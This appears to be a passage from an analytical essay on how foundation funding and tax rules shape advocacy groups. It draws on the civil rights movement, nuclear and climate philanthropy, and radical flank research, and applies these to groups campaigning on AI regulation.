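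Requests for executive action are mostly free of limits because the definition of lobbying covers only legislative bodies. Caplin & Drysdale's *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities Engaged in Advocacy on Environmental Issues* gives the example of a charity meeting a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency. Discussing proposed clean air rules isn't lobbying, but asking the official to testify in Congress for a clean air bill is. Similarly, a charity could ask the President to halt a dangerous training run under whatever powers he already has, but asking him to back a bill giving him new powers would be lobbying.

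A general call for a pause is harder to classify. The regulation describes a pamphlet that asks people to send their legislators a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America". The pamphlet isn't lobbying, because the public doesn't associate the phrase with any particular bill. In another example, a pamphlet urges readers to tell their senators to vote for the "President's plan for a drug-free America". This counts as lobbying because people widely use the phrase for a bill before Congress, even though no bill has that formal name.

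By analogy, a coupon reading "I support a pause on AI" would probably not have counted before Congress had a matching bill. A coupon reading "Ban artificial superintelligence" looks much more like support for a specific bill now that Sanders and Casar have proposed their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Calling for a detailed pause law would count even without a bill, because the definition includes specific proposals that nobody has introduced.

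These examples apply to charities that have chosen the fixed limits. Chung warns that for other charities, advocacy can count as lobbying even if it mentions no specific legislation, and cites a court case about articles that urged the public to react to general policy positions. A charity that wants to call publicly for a pause therefore has good reason to choose the fixed limits, which it can do by filing one form.

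### Does the law disfavour emergency demands?

The spending limits apply equally to modest and drastic bills. A dollar spent lobbying for whistleblower protection uses up as much of the allowance as a dollar spent lobbying for the Sanders–Casar bill. So although the law favours research over lobbying, it doesn't in itself favour incremental policy over urgent policy.

Of the five proposals ranked earlier, a charity can most freely promote the mildest and the most severe. These are the voluntary process that President Trump created by executive order and a worldwide ban, the latter as long as nobody is negotiating a treaty and the charity isn't asking Congress to act. The three proposals in between (reporting duties, licensing and a national pause) all need legislation.

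One rule, however, probably does weigh more heavily on groups that want a ban. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a group cannot be a 501(c)(3) if its main objective can be achieved only by passing or defeating legislation and it campaigns for that objective. Choosing the fixed spending limits does not exempt a group from this rule. The group can still become a 501(c)(4), but its donors then lose the deduction for their gifts.

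In *Rev. Rul. 62-71* (1962), the IRS refused charitable status to a group that promoted the single tax, a theory of taxing land. The group did research, gave lectures and published books, and the IRS accepted that some of this work would have been educational on its own. But only a legislature could put the theory into effect, and the group also encouraged political action. According to a transcription of *Determination Letter 201932017* (2019), the IRS used the same reasoning against a group that produced classroom materials but mainly sought statehood for a territory.

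A group founded to win a federal ban on superintelligence would be at similar risk. So would a group founded only to pass a whistleblower law, but incremental aims can more often be achieved without legislation. A company can agree to audits, and a standards body can publish a testing method, but no company can impose a ban on its rivals. A group has a better claim to be a charity if it wants to reduce the risk of extinction and pursues this through research, appeals to companies and requests to the executive branch as well as legislation. The rule therefore mainly disadvantages groups with a single demand that only a statute can meet.

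The lower limit on appeals to the public may also restrict campaigns for a national pause more than campaigns for a small amendment. An amendment can pass after a few meetings with congressional staff, but a pause would probably need strong public pressure, so its campaigners would probably reach their $62,500 limit sooner. This is a guess about tactics, and it doesn't apply to a campaign that relies on unpaid volunteers or avoids mentioning specific legislation.

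### Staying below the limit

Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change?* (2021) reports that many foundations use grant letters forbidding "any propaganda or attempt to influence legislation", although the law requires no such clause in a grant to a public charity. According to the IRS letter, a foundation can normally protect itself just by stating in the agreement that the grant is not earmarked for lobbying.

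The ban is still an easy precaution for a foundation's lawyers. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) explains that many funders forbid lobbying in project grants because they worry that the grants might otherwise count as earmarked for it. They could avoid this by checking the project's budget, as in the $200,000 example. Alliance for Justice advises nonprofits on advocacy and wants foundations to support more of it, and its "many" is imprecise. However, the IRS letter supports its account of the law.

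How much these clauses matter depends on a charity's other income. If all of the $2 million comes from grants that forbid lobbying, the charity can't spend any of it on lobbying, although the law would allow $250,000. If $300,000 comes from donors who set no conditions, the charity can use that money to lobby up to the full legal limit, so the clauses don't reduce its lobbying. Foundations' caution therefore restricts groups with few donors the most. It may help explain why so little AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, but a clause that forbids lobbying blocks lobbying on an audit bill as much as lobbying on a ban.

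In England and Wales, by contrast, the Charity Commission sets no percentage limit on charities' political activity. A charity may campaign to change laws or government policy in support of its charitable purposes, and may even put most or all of its resources into this for a time, but political activity can't be its reason for existing or permanently be all it does. Pressing ministers or foreign governments also counts as political activity, so a British charity can't avoid these rules by asking for a treaty instead of a bill. An established British charity could run a short emergency campaign more freely than an American one, but a group that existed only to win a ban would struggle to qualify as a charity in either country.

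## What did foundation money do to the civil rights movement?

Because American tax law treats modest and drastic bills largely alike, any moderating effect of foundation money must come mainly from selection and self-censorship. Sociologists developed their theories of this effect largely by studying the American civil rights movement, whose groups differed widely. The National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) relied mostly on negotiation, lobbying and lawsuits. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) organised sit-ins and other direct action, and later took up Black Power, which put Black self-determination ahead of integration. If donors preferred moderate groups, the groups' financial records should show it.

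### Three theories

According to the social control thesis, wealthy people fund moderate groups to protect their own position. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation had used grants to tame CORE and turn it from Black Power towards Black capitalism. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* applies similar reasoning to SNCC, though it acknowledges that local activism also drove the movement. If the thesis is right, we would expect funders to give when protest frightens the rich, choose groups that might calm things down, stop once the danger has passed, and never knowingly help militants.

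According to the channeling thesis, foundation grants steer movements towards professional organisations and moderate tactics, even when funders have no such motives and sincerely want change. Reporting requirements and the need for money can be enough to cause this. If the thesis is right, grants should concentrate in professional groups, and the groups that receive them should become more conventional, though the movement could still win a great deal.

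In his chapter of Jasper and Duyvendak's book, Edward Walker treats foundations as strategic players with their own donors, rivals and legal duties. He predicts that their giving will respond to these pressures as well as to protest, and that different foundations may push a movement in different directions. He cites research on forest certification, a system for labelling responsibly produced timber. Foundations paid to build the system instead of funding groups that might boycott timber companies. This looks like channeling, but it also created a new way to regulate the industry, and disruptive protest sometimes helped the system develop.

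Walker's own data come from 82 corporate foundations in the American health sector between 1995 and 2007. When other health foundations in the same metropolitan area gave 10% more, a corporate foundation gave about 8.5% more the following year. Its giving also rose with the number of disease advocacy groups. Walker concludes that a foundation's peers and parent company matter more than advocacy groups, but his figures support this ranking only weakly. A statistical model that includes advocacy groups explains 18% of the variation in giving, while one that includes peers explains 19% but uses about a third fewer observations. Drug companies have products to sell, unlike most civil rights donors, but funders in any field may watch what other funders do.

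### How radicals can enlarge the moderates' budgets

Herbert Haines studied the movement's finances from 1957 to 1970 in a 1984 article, and extended the work in a 1988 book. He compared seven organisations, ranking them from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to SNCC, the most radical. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book, explains that Haines counted all income from outside supporters, including individuals, churches, unions, corporations and government. His totals therefore combine foundation money with money from other donors.

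The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose dramatically during the 1960s. CORE and SNCC received less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He called this a radical flank effect, which occurs when a movement's most radical groups help or harm its moderate ones.

In his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines radicalism by how far outsiders see a group's aims, language and tactics as legitimate. Under this definition, a group can become more moderate without changing its programme. Many white Americans had once thought the NAACP radical, but it looked much safer next to SNCC.

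A company that refused to give to the Urban League in 1957 might have started giving by 1967, after its directors had watched riots on television and heard calls for Black Power. They would still refuse to fund SNCC, but they would now want somebody reasonable to negotiate with. SNCC would therefore have increased the League's budget without receiving any money itself. Moderates can also encourage this by criticising the radicals. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite a study of the Texas women's movement in which moderates made it easier to appeal to politicians by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

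We cannot tell from a list of grants whether this happened or whether donors merely selected moderates, because moderates get the money in both cases. The movement's total income is more informative. If donors had only moved their gifts from radicals to moderates, the total would not have grown. Haines found that it did, which suggests that new donors came in or old ones gave more.

His evidence has serious gaps, however. Morgan points out that Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank. He also argued that the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers made moderates more acceptable, but neither group is among the seven whose income he analysed. Timing is a further difficulty. The moderates' income began to rise in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC and nine years before Black Power became a slogan. Haines could reply that a bus boycott seemed radical enough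 in 1957. But in that case the figures may show only that protest attracts money, whichever part of the movement does the protesting. Growing public sympathy could have had the same effect. (Researchers have since tested radical flank effects in experiments, which can separate these causes better than old accounts can.)

Haines found a similar pattern in legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met long-standing demands of the moderate groups. He took this as a sign that officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones.

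Radicals don't always help, though. *Waves of Contention* (Robnett, Glasser and Trammell, 2015) compared the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements and found that a radical flank had no positive effect before or during the peak of protest if the state was repressing the movement heavily. Moderates gained by keeping their distance from radicals when there was no repression and either the peak had passed or the authorities had made concessions.

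### Did the money follow the protest?

J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert named the channeling thesis in a 1986 article, "Channeling Black Insurgency". They combined newspaper reports of movement events with funding data to test whether outside money started the movement and whether it then tamed it. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises their results.

Outside funding for the civil rights movement grew after small, disruptive local groups had mobilised. This contradicted the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who had argued in the 1970s that outside resources and professional organisers accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. Donors favoured moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s. Walker notes that foundations mostly supported professional groups, such as the civil rights lawyers of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational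 Fund, rather than grassroots ones. Funding fell after 1973, by which time disruptive protest had declined.

This evidence fits the social control thesis well, but Jenkins and Eckert also found grants to known militant organisations that seemed intended to support the militants, not to change them. Funding also did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant Black Power agenda. They concluded that money had channelled organisations in moderate directions. This is a narrower finding than that it had made the whole movement less radical, because a funded group can become more cautious while people outside it continue to make radical demands.

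The order of events also makes it harder to attribute the groups' moderation to grants. By the late 1960s the movement had new laws to enforce, which takes litigation more than protest. Some groups would probably have turned to the courts and to negotiation even without foundation grants.

Government money seems to have followed protest too. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reports a study in which counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50% more federal anti-poverty money than counties without one. Counties with more movement activity also tended to receive more. If protest attracts funds, a group that gives up protest to please a donor may weaken its own position.

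Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward had made a stronger version of that argument in 1977, claiming that poor people win concessions through disruption and that formal organisations blunt this power. Other scholars disputed the claim at length in the 1980s. According to *Organizational Issues*, they broadly agreed in the end that organisations have a taming effect on movements but sometimes help them win.

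Professional organisations can survive after the initial enthusiasm for a cause fades. Suzanne Staggenborg followed pro-choice groups over time and found that formal structures and professional staff kept them stable in bad years and made coalitions easier, but also moved them towards more conventional tactics. For a movement that needs decades of court cases or enforcement, organisations that last may be worth some loss of boldness.

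A movement may do best with a mixture of tactics. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that a greater variety of tactics among Black civil rights organisations made a desired policy outcome more likely, while a greater variety of goals increased the rate of protest. On this evidence, a foundation that adds lawyers to a movement of marchers probably helps it, unless the lawyers replace the marchers, in which case it does harm.

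### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Letters and minutes from an earlier generation show in more detail how one funder operated. In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate who objected to private property, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away through a new foundation, the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund.

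In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that this fund redirected the NAACP from fighting lynching to fighting segregated schools. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence what a vulnerable organisation decides to do. She coded the issues in the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, when education began to take over.

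At first the Garland Fund supported the NAACP's own priority, the fight against lynching. It gave about $3,400 in 1922 and 1923 to publicise a federal anti-lynching bill, which had passed the House but died in the Senate. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board, sent the Fund five recommendations, with work against lynching first and school funding last.

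In May 1929 the Fund stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its directors or committees sponsored. That October a committee of Johnson and two white directors proposed giving the NAACP roughly $300,000 for a civil rights campaign. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. By the following spring the committee had dropped that item and cut the plan to $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing. The board approved the reduced plan by six votes to five.

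Walter White, Johnson's colleague at the NAACP, had to draft the proposal. When the Garland Fund's treasurer complained that he was slow, White asked what the treasurer wanted and promised, "I will give you what you want." He later sent a draft and said he had "no pride of authorship". Francis reads the delay as quiet resistance. Before the Garland Fund, the NAACP had never received a foundation grant or a donation of $1,000 or more, so White could not easily refuse.

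Some scholars argue instead that the NAACP changed issues strategically to survive, an explanation they call organisational maintenance. Francis accepts part of this but thinks it leaves out how little power Black leaders had in dealing with white donors. The two accounts differ on how freely the NAACP chose, but in both, money helped change its agenda.

Francis's count of board discussions is weaker evidence than the letters. A board that has just won a large grant for school lawsuits will naturally spend more time discussing schools. The NAACP also continued to press Congress for an anti-lynching law, as she acknowledges, though with fewer resources. The Fund had planned to pay for more than education, but the Depression shrank its assets. In 1934 the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, concluded that the $10,000 then available could not cover lawsuits over both schools and transport.

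The Fund probably didn't make the NAACP more moderate, either. The Fund's board included communists, and Garland himself complained that the NAACP was not radical enough to deserve the money. Nathan Margold, the lawyer who planned the lawsuits, wanted to attack school segregation itself rather than take the incremental course of suing for equal funding. But the Fund did move the NAACP from an urgent goal to a slower one that was at least as ambitious. An anti-lynching law was meant to stop murders soon, whereas the school campaign did not win *Brown v. Board of Education* until 1954.

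### Who changed whom?

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes Francis's reading. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarises their 2020 debate, in which Witt argued that the NAACP's leaders had subtly taken over the Fund's resources and used them for an agenda they already had. Johnson's seat on the Fund's board makes this plausible, but his 1924 recommendations count against it, since they put schools last.

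Witt has since changed his mind. His 2025 history, *The Radical Fund*, covers the Fund's dealings with unions and communists as well as the NAACP. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) describes the relationship as one of "mutual remaking". The Fund connected groups that might otherwise have ignored each other. Black organisations learned how to organise industrial unions from the garment workers' leader Sidney Hillman, and labour organisations learned from Black ones how badly racism in white unions obstructed that work.

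Witt also explains the close vote of 1930, when Communist directors and their allies, including Baldwin, wanted to support groups that campaigned for Black self-determination in the South. Liberals and social democrats preferred the NAACP and won by one vote. If one director had switched sides, the money could have gone to much more radical groups, and the NAACP might have kept lynching at the top of its agenda for longer. A funder's effect on a movement can evidently depend on a narrow disagreement among a dozen people. Witt adds that committees had almost complete control over grants in their own fields, and that a growing share of the money went to projects sponsored by insiders.

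*Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022), a lecture on the Fund, puts the amount actually paid to the NAACP at barely $30,000. Francis claims that *Brown* would never have happened without the Fund, which is a lot to attribute to such a small sum. The lawyers kept the campaign going for about two decades after the grant, so by then they must have had their own reasons for it. But their persistence could also mean that a modest early grant can set an organisation's direction long after the money has gone.

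This history may show activists that they can bargain with funders. The Forge, a publication for organisers, concludes from it that groups can do more than accept or refuse a funder's money, because routine decisions about grant reports and programme design also affect strategy. The legal historian Mary Dudziak (2025), replying to Witt, hopes that today's rich will not treat the Garland Fund as a template. She thinks the civil rights movement's broader lesson is the value of mass mobilisation, a view consistent with Jenkins and Eckert's finding that protest came before the money.

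Witt also questions whether funding for one tactic has to crowd out others. The legal scholar David Pozen has proposed that changes in tax law since 1969 push foundations towards litigation. Witt answers that if lawsuits become cheaper, a movement that needs both lawsuits and marches will spend the savings on both. Money changes the mix only if one tactic can replace the other, or if factions disagree about which tactics are best. In the second case, it may help one faction win. People who want AI audits and people who want a ban on superintelligence often disagree in this way.

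### What carries over to AI groups

Most AI governance groups began as professional organisations with paid staff and grants, not as local protest groups that later hired lawyers. McCarthy and Zald's description of a professional movement fits them well, even if McCarthy and Zald misjudged the origins of civil rights protest. In such a movement, people make careers as activists, and money comes from outside grants or from scattered donors who have no say in decisions.

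It is harder to defend AI funders by arguing that grants merely follow protest, because many AI groups received grants before there was much public protest. Funders could therefore influence which groups existed and what they first asked for. Francis expects funders to have the most power when an organisation is young and other donors are scarce. The NAACP was 20 years old and had dues-paying members when the Garland Fund redesigned its programme, so historians can compare what it wanted before and after. An AI group that started with a grant from its main funder may have no earlier agenda to compare.

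Channeling originally meant a shift from protest to professional work, which can't have happened to groups that were professional from the start. But if the thesis is right and a mass movement against advanced AI grows, foundations should favour its most professional organisations, and those organisations should become less disruptive after receiving grants.

The radical flank effect could operate sooner. A loud campaign to ban superintelligence might persuade nervous donors to support groups that ask for audits. In that case, growth in the audit groups' budgets would not show that funders had diverted money from the ban campaign, because without the campaign those donors might have given nothing. But the effect depends on donors who can give more. In the 1960s, churches, unions, companies and the government could all increase their support. AI safety groups depend heavily on one grantmaker,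 and if a ban campaign makes that grantmaker prefer moderates, the grantmaker may move money to them from bolder groups. To tell whether the audit groups' money was new or moved, researchers would have to check whether those groups gained new donors after the campaign began and whether total funding for the field rose.

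## What did foundation money do in nuclear and climate politics?

Like AI governance groups, many groups that work on nuclear weapons and climate change are professional organisations that depend on grants. They also work on a possible catastrophe and disagree about whether to manage the danger or end it. Arms controllers try to limit nuclear arsenals, while abolitionists want to outlaw them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has these weapons has joined it. In climate politics, some groups want to tax or cap emissions, and others want governments to stop all new oil and gas projects.

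### Who pays nuclear think tanks?

For *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of think tank funding, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed analysts and grant managers and also checked the donor lists of 45 leading institutions. They started with a global index's top 40 think tanks for foreign policy and top 40 for defence, which came to 53 without duplicates. They then dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that works on corruption.

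All 45 think tanks had taken money from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence (the threat of nuclear retaliation) or from companies that help make nuclear weapons. The governments had funded 91% of them, and the companies 58%.

The broad definition covers 39 states, including every country then in NATO, so a grant from the Danish foreign ministry counts just as one from the Pentagon does. Some of the gifts were small, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the top-ranked defence think tank, reported between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from eleven nuclear contractors in a single year. Every think tank in the sample took such money, so there is no group without it for comparison, and the donor lists alone can't show that the money changed what anybody wrote.

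The interviews provide more direct evidence. One former grant manager had worked for the foreign ministry of a country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. For several years, this person said, the ministry had been promoting "step-by-step" arms control thinkers and trying to avoid the treaty banning nuclear weapons, because it thought cautious arms control would offend its major allies less. This is the clearest case in either field of a funder preferring incremental policy to a ban, and its preference was not based on which approach would make nuclear war less likely.

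One analyst who admitted to self-censorship told Egeland and Pelopidas that they dropped topics donors or managers would dislike "all the time". Another, who studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed state, avoided the most controversial subjects. A third said that colleagues suggested writing about terrorists instead of government militarism, and that editors tried to make the analyst's wording more conservative. In a case of direct interference, a senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder.

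Egeland and Pelopidas deliberately left out money from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, an amount they believe is tiny by comparison. Their findings therefore apply most directly to AI policy research that AI companies or governments fund, and are weaker evidence about philanthropists.

### Why the MacArthur Foundation left

MacArthur, a legacy foundation, supported nuclear work for decades. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that private philanthropy spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues, with about $15 million of it coming from MacArthur. According to an older GiveWell overview, *Nuclear Security*, most foundation money went to policy research and graduate education, with less going to advocacy and unofficial talks between experts and officials.

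In 2015 MacArthur adopted the ambitious goal of getting every country to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. It hoped for a stronger system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. This was one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes that aim at transformative change. MacArthur used more conventional methods to pursue it, funding policy research, dialogue between governments, and training. By June 2020 it had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million.

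It also hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. In *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) distinguished between "palliative" gains, which slow a decline, "stabilizing" gains, which keep things from getting worse, and "transformative" gains, which make things better. Most of the progress they found on treaties and diplomacy was palliative. Grantees had kept experts and officials talking while the United States withdrew from several agreements, including the nuclear deal with Iran.

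Grantees had also contributed to some concrete results. The United States closed a plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn plutonium into reactor fuel, and paid for research into running submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons. But the evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from such results to the goals for 2025 and 2030. A worldwide agreement needed political will from top government leaders, and the evaluators doubted that more research and dialogue would create that will.

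The evaluators thought the political climate, missing data or gaps in the strategy might each explain the slow progress. They did not conclude that the grants had been wasted, and they listed opportunities for further work. The MacArthur Foundation warned that the evaluation did not assess grantees' work in general and that applying it more broadly would be a misuse. But in 2021 the foundation announced that it would stop making nuclear grants in 2023. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that the foundation could not see how to reach its goals in time.

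Some people in the field found this explanation odd. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why MacArthur had not changed the goal and moved the money to work with better prospects. The association had a stake in the answer, since MacArthur provided $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, objected to how MacArthur had measured success. He counted every year without a nuclear war as a success that grants had helped bring about, although no evaluation could have shown how much they helped. He also said the foundation's new leaders wanted to spend on other problems, so the missing line of sight may not have been the only reason.

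In The Hill's *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, guessed that MacArthur had a different motive and had lost faith in the cautious, step-by-step approach. He argued that the field should directly attack the belief that nuclear weapons keep countries safe. MacArthur's last round of grants, worth $30 million, partly fits his guess. Some of it paid for a research network to challenge deterrence theory, and Chang and colleagues wrote that the foundation was now less focused on "discrete policy outcomes". But the round also supported established organisations and their dialogues with officials.

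MacArthur left nuclear funding because its grantees' results were not adding up to something much larger by a fixed date. The grantees had achieved several incremental results, so MacArthur would probably have stayed if foundations simply rewarded those. A deadline like this can count against slow diplomacy as much as against preparations for an emergency.

The effect on the field is still uncertain. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but put the yearly shortfall at only about $5 million because another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give about $10 million a year. Evaluators hired by the MacArthur Foundation to review the final grants found many core organisations had made progress in replacing the money, but thought the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment". Grantees said in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding,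 MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* that nuclear security was having more trouble than the other fields MacArthur was leaving, partly because it already had so few funders.

### The climate bill of 2010

American climate foundations put much of their effort into passing a single cap-and-trade law. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit, and companies that can cut their emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to others. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2009, but it failed in the Senate the next year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* describes the campaign for the law as well funded and tightly managed.

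The Hewlett and Packard foundations were among the campaign's largest supporters, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020). Critics have often blamed the defeat on the campaign's top-down approach and its neglect of grassroots groups. They argue that senators heard from environmental organisations and their business allies, but not from enough angry voters.

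Hewlett's Jonathan Pershing stressed a different requirement, support from both parties. He said no major American environmental law has passed without it and concluded that funders "can't just work with the guys on the left" (Gunther 2018, *The failure of climate philanthropy*, a version of the Chronicle article).

Both explanations could be right, since the bill needed Republican votes and may have needed public pressure to get them. Congress also considered the bill during a deep recession, which would have hurt any campaign for costlier energy. A large budget and an insider strategy were not enough to pass it, but that doesn't show a grassroots campaign would have won, because nobody tried one on the same scale.

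The bill was not an especially modest demand either. A binding national cap on emissions goes well beyond reporting requirements, even though it bans no fuel and lets companies decide where to make cuts. The critics mainly objected to how the foundations campaigned, and a grassroots movement could have campaigned for the same cap.

### What climate foundations paid for afterwards

Nisbet's *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (2018) reviewed 2,502 grants that 19 large American foundations made between 2011 and 2015. His *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the total as $556 million, while Axios' *Foundations wary of carbon capture and nukes in climate fight* (2018) reported $567 million. The difference is too small to affect the pattern of grants.

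About a quarter of the money, $140.3 million, promoted renewable energy and energy efficiency. Another 27% went to communication, media and mobilisation, much of it through major environmental groups, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent*. Less than $2 million went to energy research and to capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, and none of the money went to nuclear power.

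Nisbet also found that the foundations favoured "insider" groups, which negotiate, build coalitions and compromise, over "outsider" groups that specialise in grassroots organising. The foundations kept this preference for years after the insiders' biggest campaign had failed. This pattern is what the channeling thesis predicts, though the foundations may still have thought insider groups were more likely to succeed. Inside Philanthropy also notes that Hewlett and Packard funded some grassroots organising, increasingly so after 2009.

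Nisbet's work is weaker evidence of how drastic a climate policy the foundations wanted, because he sorted groups by how they worked, and an insider group can negotiate for a drastic law. His other criticism, that foundations ignored nuclear power and carbon capture, is about technology, and a foundation could accept it completely without becoming more sympathetic to emergency demands.

The Nathan Cummings Foundation paid for Nisbet's research, and Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* reports that the foundation had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, which promotes nuclear power. That is a reason to be careful with his view of what foundations should have funded, but the grants are a matter of record. Like most studies of grants, his leaves out rejected applications, so it can't rule out that outsider groups applied less often or less well.

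### A fund for disruptive protest

In 2019, Aileen Getty, a granddaughter of the oil magnate J. Paul Getty, set up the Climate Emergency Fund with the filmmaker Rory Kennedy and the investor Trevor Neilson. That spring, the protest group Extinction Rebellion had blocked roads and bridges in central London, and schoolchildren in many countries were striking over climate change. The founders wanted to get money quickly to such protesters, whom most large foundations avoided. They began with about $600,000, and the film director Adam McKay later pledged $4 million.

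The Climate Emergency Fund later supported Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022 that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. The group's members blocked motorways and threw soup at the glass protecting Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. The fund is a charity and pays only for legal activities, such as recruitment and training, so activists take the legal risks themselves.

Organised philanthropy can therefore pay for urgent demands and for tactics that most of the public dislikes. But the donors had to create a new institution to do it, as we would expect if established foundations were biased against disruptive groups and other donors then noticed the gap. The new fund filled only part of that gap. Nisbet's 19 foundations gave an average of about $111 million a year, while the Climate Emergency Fund has given a few million. However, protest is cheap because volunteers do most of the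 work, so a small grant may pay for a lot of it.

A specialist fund can also support protests that might embarrass a general-purpose foundation. Its donors have already accepted the risk of hostile headlines, whereas a general-purpose foundation has grantees in other fields who might suffer from them. Donors who give through a fund are also less likely to be named in coverage of the soup-throwing protest.

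The results are hard to judge. The Labour Party won the 2024 British general election after promising not to issue licences for new oil and gas fields. Just Stop Oil claimed success the following year, when it announced an end to its street protests. But conventional environmental groups had campaigned for the same policy, and Labour could have adopted it even if Just Stop Oil had not blocked roads.

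### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A funder who dislikes disruptive protest might still benefit from it, if Haines was right that radicals made moderate civil rights groups more attractive to donors. Researchers can test part of his idea with experiments that show people the same moderate group with and without a radical one beside it.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, one with 485 people in Britain and one with 455 in the United States. Each participant read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. The British groups opposed a university's decision to offer fewer environmentally friendly meals, and the American groups wanted to ban fracking. In some versions both groups were peaceful, in others both were violent, and in the rest the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent.

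Participants then rated their support for each group from 1 to 7, for example by saying whether they would join its protests or give it money. The descriptions of a group's own actions stayed the same, so differences in its ratings came from what participants read about other groups. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

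| Experiment | Group | Support when both groups act alike | Support when the other group contrasts | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Peaceful | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Britain | Violent | 2.07 | 1.86 | 0.19 (could be chance) |
| United States | Peaceful | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| United States | Violent | 2.70 | 1.91 | 0.54 |

In the British experiment, the peaceful group benefited from the presence of a violent one. In the American experiment, the main effect was that the violent group lost support. The peaceful group gained about half a point among Americans who already sympathised with environmental causes, but a direct test did not confirm that sympathisers reacted differently from other people. Neither experiment showed that the violent group harmed the peaceful one.

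An earlier pair of experiments found a clearer benefit. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) gave 2,772 people descriptions of the animal rights and climate movements. People supported moderate groups more when the descriptions included a radical group that used extreme tactics. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect.

This result counts against the hope that calls to ban superintelligence will make AI audits look reasonable. ControlAI, for example, makes an extreme demand but uses only conventional tactics. Dasch and colleagues also defined radical groups by their methods, not their demands, so their experiments didn't test the effect of a polite campaign for a drastic policy.

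Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown were also more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and other news that month might explain some of it, because the survey had no comparison group of people beyond the protests' reach.

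Research on votes and public debate is less encouraging for radicals. Dasch and colleagues cite studies finding that violent civil rights protests shifted public discussion towards social control and moved white voters towards the Republicans, that the Green Party lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for a protest movement. But they also cite a radical campaign against fossil fuels that improved how the media framed the climate debate. A radical group could therefore help a moderate one raise money while making the law they both want harder to pass.

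Academics who study protest tend to think disruption works. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 of them, mostly sociologists and political scientists, what makes movements succeed. They ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor, and 90% thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at governments were at least somewhat effective. But their view of disruption depended heavily on whether the public supports the cause. For causes the public knows about and supports, 69% considered disruptive tactics effective, compared with 30% for causes that are well known but unpopular.

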